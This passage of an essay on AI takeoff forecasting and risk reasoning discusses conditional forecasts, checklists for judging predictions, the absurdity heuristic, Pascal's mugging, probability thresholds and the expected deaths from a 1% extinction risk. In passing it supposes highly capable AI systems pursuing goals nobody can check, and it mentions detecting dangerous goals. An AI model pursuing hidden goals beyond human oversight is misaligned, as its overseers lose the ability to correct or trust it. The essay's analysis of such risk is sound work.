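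AI forecasters may help more with conditional questions, such as the probability of a takeoff in under a year if an Automated Coder exists. Much of the takeoff debate depends on such questions, which are also more useful for decisions. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a government that knows an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

About a year before Alexander's *Open Thread 461*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but still trailed top superforecasters, and a new test was under way. The British startup Cassi disagreed. Alexander reports that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, though having paying customers is not evidence of accuracy.

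Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead people about cause and effect. Suppose a government is much more likely to slow AI down if it sees warning signs of danger:

| | Chance of this case | Chance that the government slows AI | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs appear | 20% | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| No warning signs | 80% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

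Slowing down halves the risk in both rows. But overall, a catastrophe is almost five times as likely after a slowdown (7.1%) as without one (1.5%), because governments in this example mostly slow AI down when it is already dangerous.

The remedy is to ask about each case separately, which is easier for AI than for people. Ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which no human panel would work through but an AI system could do easily. It could also repeat the exercise after every new model, as the institute's dashboard already does each week for simpler questions. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI can separate causes from coincidences. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times, so they know what the change caused. Good results would be encouraging, but the game's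 rules stay fixed, and forecasting a takeoff means predicting events that have never happened and that nobody can replay.

### Six questions to ask about a takeoff forecast

1. What exactly would have to happen? Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, because the question only required AI to do well in graduate exams. A forecast of a hard takeoff has to say where the takeoff starts, where it ends and how long it may last.
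2. By when, and when did the person say so? Without the original date, a forecaster can keep moving the deadline and never be wrong.
3. What does the forecast assume? The most important assumption is usually that nobody slows AI down. For takeoff, that includes shortages of chips and electricity as well as laws.
4. Which input matters most, and where did it come from? Cotra's 2020 forecast was about twenty years too late mainly because it assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. This was also the input she trusted least.
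5. What has this person predicted before about similar things, and who checked? A record on AI benchmarks is relevant to when takeoff might start, but much less so to how it would end.
6. What would change their mind? Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to be far away should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Someone who expects takeoff in 2027 should be able to name a result that would make them push the date back, and say how far.

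## Whether a small chance of catastrophe can be dismissed as absurd

Many people who hear that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone dismiss the idea as too silly to examine, so they never ask these six questions. Many published estimates are higher, but 1% is a good test case because someone who believes it still expects humanity to survive.

### The case for dismissal

People who dismiss such warnings have better reasons than they usually give. The most obvious is that earlier prophecies failed. William Miller convinced thousands of Americans that Christ would return by 1844. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The 1960 model of world population that Thorstad cites put doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

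Anyone can also invent a way for the world to end and make it sound researched by adding a number. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a probability proves nothing without evidence to support it. Some people make forecasts to get attention. Harford gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods didn't work especially well but who heavily advertised his successes.

Attention is also limited, and Harford worries that AI is distracting people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Someone who acts on every argument they can't refute is also easy to mislead. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend's complaint that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander defends compartmentalisation, or keeping some conclusions apart from the beliefs one acts on. A person who can't find the mistake in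 a persuasive pamphlet may still be wise not to sell their house because of it.

These are good reasons to give a new prophecy little weight at first, but not to give it none. Under another version of Laplace's rule, the chance of success after n failures in a row is 1 ÷ (n + 2), so after 200 failed prophecies, the next would have about a 0.5% chance of coming true. This is arguably too high, since most prophets had no evidence at all. But if warnings based on evidence belong in a different class from Miller's, his failure is hardly a reason to reject them.

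Failed predictions of extinction are also weak evidence because nobody would be left to record a successful one. Warnings of smaller disasters are a fairer test, and some of those came true. Price (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger* in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in its booster rockets, warned that the cold made the launch too dangerous. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died.

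NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of a catastrophic space shuttle failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster.

### When strangeness is evidence

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky called the habit of judging a claim improbable because it doesn't resemble anything familiar the "absurdity heuristic". Alexander's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* quotes his account of when this habit misleads people. Sometimes they know a law that should override their first impression, as when a helium balloon rises although most objects fall. Sometimes they have abstract evidence, such as a study's results, but trust it less than their sense of what is normal. And sometimes the familiar pattern ends before the period they are predicting does, which Yudkowsky thinks is usually true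 of predictions fifty years ahead.

In 1913 the American inventor Lee de Forest was tried for fraud, partly because he had told investors that it would be possible to transmit the human voice across the Atlantic within a few years. His accusers called this absurd, but engineers did it in 1915.

How strange a claim seems depends partly on the listener's experience, so strangeness is weak evidence about an unfamiliar technology. Yudkowsky goes further and says that over the last few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to trust their sense of the absurd. This is probably too strong, because his examples are absurd-sounding predictions that came true, and people tend to forget the ones that didn't.

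A fair test of whether strangeness justifies dismissing a prediction would need a list of every strange prediction made in, say, 1900. Suppose 2% of them came true. Strangeness would then be strong evidence against a prediction, but someone who knew nothing else about it should still give it a 2% chance, which is twice the 1% that critics wanted to dismiss. To justify a chance of one in a million by strangeness alone, critics would need to show that only about one in a million equally strange predictions comes true.

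Strangeness can still be a good reason to stop investigating. Alexander had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but only by assuming that Saudi builders can't work at a tenth of the usual price. Checking their prices would in turn require assuming that they have no secret construction technology. Every argument eventually depends on rejecting some possibility as too absurd to check.

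Alexander suggests that people record their predictions to learn whether they stop checking too soon. If things they give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they are dismissing too much. He also suggests asking why a claim came up. If someone guesses that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, nothing makes that number more likely than any other. Neom deserves more thought because a government has promised to build it, so a sceptic should explain why it would spend $500 billion on a bad idea. Alexander's explanation is that the ruler is overambitious and people are afraid to object.

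Some of the people warning about AI also build it, and this needs an explanation too. Price discusses a *Nature* editorial suggesting that talk of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. That might explain what some executives say, but it doesn't explain well why academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, or Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic, give the same warning. Alexander says he dislikes explaining away people's beliefs by their motives because he thinks such arguments always fail.

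It also helps to say what a claim would contradict. Yudkowsky notes that, as far as anyone knows, none of the twentieth century's surprises violated the conservation of energy, so a patent office can reject a perpetual motion machine without building it. A hard takeoff would break the usual pattern in which fast growth slows down, but not a law of physics. Someone who finds takeoff absurd for this reason is making Thorstad's argument. Once they state that reason, others can look for exceptions to the pattern and ask whether AI research would be one.

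### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Giving catastrophe a chance far below 1% requires a great deal of confidence, and an argument can't supply more confidence than people have in the argument itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, this is the risk if the report's reasoning is sound. The overall risk is:

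P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and that the risk is 1 in 100 if it does. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of the total risk therefore comes from the possibility of a mistake, and the total would hardly change if the report had calculated one in a trillion instead.

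A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although they know lives depend on them. Experts in the hard sciences also make mistakes. In 1954, American weapons designers predicted that a nuclear test would release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 megatons because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

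Safety reports have had such flaws too. One influential analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk that a particle collider on Long Island would create planet-destroying matter at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. The collider had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival so far. Any observers would find that their own planet had survived, even if most planets like it hadn't. After correcting for this, they estimated an even lower risk, but nobody could have known in advance that the mistake would be harmless.

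The physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a much more extreme figure for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, a less than 10^-40 chance that it would create a disastrous black hole, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Someone who had made a claim with that much confidence every second since the Big Bang should expect never to have been wrong. The disaster may well be impossible, but no chain of human reasoning is that reliable. The collider's safe operation since then doesn't show that the risk was that low, because it would be almost as unsurprising if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

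Independent arguments are a better way to justify low figures. The physicists' report on black holes contained three arguments against the danger. Black holes that small should evaporate. If they don't, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that is wrong too, dense stars should have swallowed such black holes, yet those stars still exist. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. But arguments by the same people in the same field usually share some assumptions, so the true chance is higher.

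Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* uses the example of an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. This is the confidence inside the argument. Confidence outside it has to allow for the chance that the model is broken, perhaps because a programmer made a mistake or somebody swapped the candidates' names. In that case, readers should return to what they would have believed without the model, which for two candidates is about 50%. So an argument for safety that someone trusts 99% can lower their probability of disaster by at most a factor of 100, however low a figure it gives. Someone who claims to have proved that AI will certainly kill everyone should become less confident for the same reason.

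### Does this inflate every far-fetched risk?

The obvious objection is that the same reasoning could make anything look dangerous. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that physics is wrong in a way that could make dropping a pencil destroy the world, and a 1 in 100 chance that it would in that case, then the overall risk is 1 in 100,000. By this reasoning, nobody should ever drop a pencil.

Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world. If physics is wrong, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. Alexander makes a similar point about a lottery with a billion players. The draw might be rigged, but there is no more reason to think someone rigged it for Bob than for anybody else, so Bob's chance of winning stays at one in a billion. The possibility that our reasoning is mistaken raises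 the risk of a particular disaster only if we would have some reason to expect that disaster if the reasoning were wrong.

The combined risk from all dangers also has a limit. If a hundred unrelated dangers each had a 1% chance of ending the world in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. Humanity would be very unlikely to survive a decade, let alone the 200,000 years it has existed. Most disasters that people can imagine must therefore be much less likely, and anyone who gives one of them a 1% chance has to explain what makes it different.

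But this answer leaves the risk if the argument is flawed very uncertain, and Ord and colleagues call that risk the hardest part of the formula to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of one in 100 in the example above, the total would be only about two in a billion. So the formula doesn't show that AI is dangerous, only that a sceptic who defends a figure of one in a billion has to say what would happen if their main argument were wrong. If they argue that AI research can't accelerate and it does, companies would have machines far more capable than people and no reliable way to check what those machines were trying to do. This is a much more specific reason to expect trouble than anyone has for the pencil.

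### Pascal's mugging

Another common way to dismiss a small risk is to call it "Pascal's mugging". The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an enormous number of people. The number takes only a few symbols to write but is far larger than the number of atoms in the known universe. The chance that the stranger is telling the truth is minute, but it isn't nearly as small as the number is large, so anyone who multiplies the two will pay. Yudkowsky was sure this was wrong but couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

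Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to repay him the next day by magic. Pascal gives this a probability of one in 10 quadrillion. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life:

1,000 quadrillion days × 1 in 10 quadrillion = 100 days

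Pascal seems to be trading the equivalent of one day for an expected hundred, so he hands over the wallet. If he had named a probability a thousand times lower, the mugger could have offered a thousand times as many days.

A 1% chance of extinction is very different, because it is 100 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave. The loss is also fixed at the death of everyone alive, so nobody can increase it just by naming a bigger number. People also take 1% chances of death seriously in ordinary life. Price estimates that there are about 100,000 commercial flights a day. If each had a 1% chance of crashing, about a thousand would crash every day and hardly anyone would fly.

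Price replies to the mugging objection by saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is true, but a mugger could also claim a 1% chance of being honest, and Pascal would have no reason to believe him. The reply works only for people who have an independent reason to think the chance of disaster is around 1%.

People confuse the two cases partly because some arguments about extinction do resemble the mugging. Suppose humanity could last another billion years, with ten billion people born each century. Extinction would then prevent 10^17 lives, and reducing its probability by one in a trillion would save 100,000 lives on average. That result depends almost entirely on the huge number of future lives, and a reader may reasonably object to it. But someone who thinks the risk is 1% doesn't need this argument, because a 1% risk to the eight billion people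 alive today is already serious.

People can also easily confuse the size of a risk with how much one person can change it. An election may be evenly balanced even though a single vote has perhaps a one in ten million chance of deciding it. Similarly, if 10,000 people working together could halve a 1% risk of extinction, each would reduce it by an average of one in two million. One of them might feel they were giving up a career for a tiny chance of making a difference. But with eight billion lives at risk, that reduction would save 4,000 lives in expectation, and a government that could employ all 10,000 people would be deciding whether to reduce the risk by half a percentage point.

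### Thresholds for small probabilities

Pascal could have kept his wallet by ignoring very small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived it in 2019 as "Nicolausian discounting". Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* quotes Monton's rule, which is to round small probabilities down to zero and then choose the option with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

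The main difficulty with rounding small probabilities down to zero is deciding which probabilities to round. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A 1% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 365,000 per day. Someone who ignored any probability below 1 in 100,000 would ignore the risk each day and never act on it. They could also divide the 1% into 10,000 ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a one in a million chance, and ignore each of those.

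Adding the pieces together before applying the threshold helps but doesn't solve the problem. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either still leads a person to accept some offers like the mugger's or produces circular preferences, where a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Ignoring small differences in probability has a similar danger. Imagine 2,000 buttons, each of which pays $10 and adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance that you die tonight. If you ignore differences that small, you will press every button, which earns you $20,000 but makes your death certain.

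The choice of threshold is also arbitrary. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a better justification, that our evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable events any definite probability. Pascal can't tell whether the mugger's chance is one in 10 quadrillion or a thousand times less, so he may sometimes have good reason to treat it as zero. A sceptic who made the same argument about AI wouldn't be justified in choosing zero, because evidence too coarse to distinguish 1% from 0.01% would leave both figures open.

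### The defence of fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson takes the opposite side and defends fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes this as the view that however good a guaranteed outcome is, a chance of something sufficiently better is preferable, no matter how tiny the chance. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) asks readers to choose between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research with a minute chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. He thinks they should fund the research, because every way of avoiding this conclusion has worse consequences.

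One of Wilkinson's arguments uses a series of small trades. If you could save one life for certain, you would surely accept a 99% chance of saving ten instead, and then a 98% chance of saving a hundred. Each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. After about 3,700 trades, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in 10 quadrillion, as in the mugging. To avoid ending up there, you have to refuse one of these trades, each of which looks excellent, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their decisions depend on distant events that they can't affect.

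The main difficulty with fanaticism is that a fanatic would give up a guaranteed utopia for a minute chance of a sufficiently better one, and nearly always end up with nothing. A fanatic would also have no general objection to paying the mugger. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some arguments like Wilkinson's cause trouble only for crude alternatives to fanaticism, while others raise problems that fanatics face too. Tarsney (2026) takes an intermediate position: a rational person may give extreme risks more or less weight, but the most thorough versions of both fanaticism and its rejection are irrational.

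Philosophers may never agree on this, but the dispute matters little for a risk of 1%, because the thresholds that people have proposed or used as examples are far lower:

| Threshold or example | Probability | How many times larger 1% is |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, who compared it with a middle-aged man's chance of dying on a given day | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| A common rule among regulators for the lifetime risk from a chemical | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
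| Pascal's estimate in Bostrom's story | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 100 trillion |
| An example in *Strong longtermism is subject to worries about fanaticism* of a probability that people are tempted to disregard | 1 in 10^20 | 10^18 |

Even Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, by far the highest, would exclude a 1% risk only if the risk were divided into smaller pieces. His own example shows why dividing it would be a mistake. A man with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 31% chance of dying within ten years, so he can sensibly ignore the danger when planning his afternoon but not when deciding whether to make a will.

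### Eighty million expected deaths

If AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today, the expected loss is:

1% × 8 billion = 80 million lives

A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people would mean an expected loss of 80 million lives. That figure averages over the 1% chance that everyone dies and the 99% chance that AI doesn't kill everyone, so it doesn't describe any single outcome. For a catastrophe that kills only a tenth of humanity, a 1% chance would mean an expected loss of eight million.

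Some people think risking everyone's death is worse than losing the expected number of lives for certain, since nobody would be left to recover. Ord and colleagues avoid this dispute by treating the expected number of deaths as a minimum measure of how bad the risk is. On their view, a 1% chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 80 million certain deaths, roughly the number who died in the Second World War.

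An expected loss this large is a strong reason to look for ways to reduce the risk, but it doesn't show which of them to use. A policy can save only the part of the 80 million that it actually prevents, and it may cost lives in other ways. Suppose better AI would soon save three million lives a year by speeding up medical research. Here are three imaginary policies:

| Policy | Risk of extinction afterwards | Expected lives saved | Lives lost through slower medicine | Net effect |
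|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests that delay new models by four months | 0.9% | 8 million | 1 million | 7 million saved |
| A five-year pause that every company observes | 0.5% | 40 million | 15 million | 25 million saved |
| A five-year pause that only the careful companies observe | 1.2% | −16 million | 5 million | 21 million lost |

The second and third policies might look identical in a newspaper, but they differ in whether everyone obeys, which we can't tell from the original 1%. The third makes extinction more likely because the careless companies take the lead.

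The money could also save lives elsewhere. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that one of the best health programmes in poor countries saves a life for about $3,500. If such programmes could absorb $10 billion at that price, they would save almost three million people. To match that, $10 billion spent on AI safety would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.036 percentage points, from 1% to 0.964%. Even for so small a reduction, someone has to explain what the money would buy and why it would help.

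The AI forecasters that Harford cites put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 8.5% from any cause and less than 5% from AI. On those estimates, a large part of the risk comes from other causes. A policy that made AI safer but left countries less prepared for a pandemic might not reduce the total risk. AI could also help prevent some of the other catastrophes, in which case delaying it would make them more likely.

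Price argues that the burden of proof should fall on people who want to dismiss the risk. Emergency rooms work this way, accepting many false alarms to miss few heart attacks. Courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price suggests about 1 in 10 million as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI, based on the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation.

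This limit would be extremely hard to meet. If an argument for safety has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk in the flawed case must be below 1 in 10,000, and few new technologies could be shown to meet that condition. Price's emergency room is a good model for deciding whether to investigate, but a worse one for deciding whether to stop AI development. A false alarm in an emergency room usually leads only to some unnecessary tests, while stopping AI development over a false alarm could lead to millions of deaths. The burden of proof should therefore depend on what someone proposes to do. An estimated 1% chance of catastrophe, with some reasons behind it, is enough to justify research, inspections and emergency plans, but a government that wants to ban something also needs evidence that the ban would work.

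### How to reject a stated 1%

A sceptic doesn't have to accept a 1% estimate just because somebody has stated it. If the person offers no reasons, the sceptic can keep their earlier estimate, as Pascal should have done with the mugger. If there are reasons, the sceptic can look for a flaw in them. Suppose the 1% comes from a 10% chance of a hard takeoff and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone. Evidence that the second figure should be 1% would reduce the total to 0.1%. A sceptic could also point out that the forecaster ignored the chance of a government stepping in, or left out one of the steps.

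Finding such a flaw doesn't always lower the estimate. If the forecaster had also left out soft takeoffs, or misuse of AI by terrorists, correcting the estimate would raise it. And even if the whole argument is worthless, that doesn't make the risk zero, because a bad argument for a danger isn't evidence of safety.

The alternative is to find better evidence for a lower number. For example, researchers might show that they can reliably detect and correct dangerous goals in AI systems more capable than themselves, or that automated research stalls without more chips. Such evidence can lower the estimate only as far as people can trust it. Suppose a sceptic who would otherwise accept the 1% is 90% confident in an argument that would make the risk practically zero if it were right. The 10% chance that the argument is wrong leaves them with a risk of 0.1%, or eight million expected deaths. A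 second argument, equally good and entirely independent of the first, would reduce this to 0.01%, or 800,000 expected deaths.
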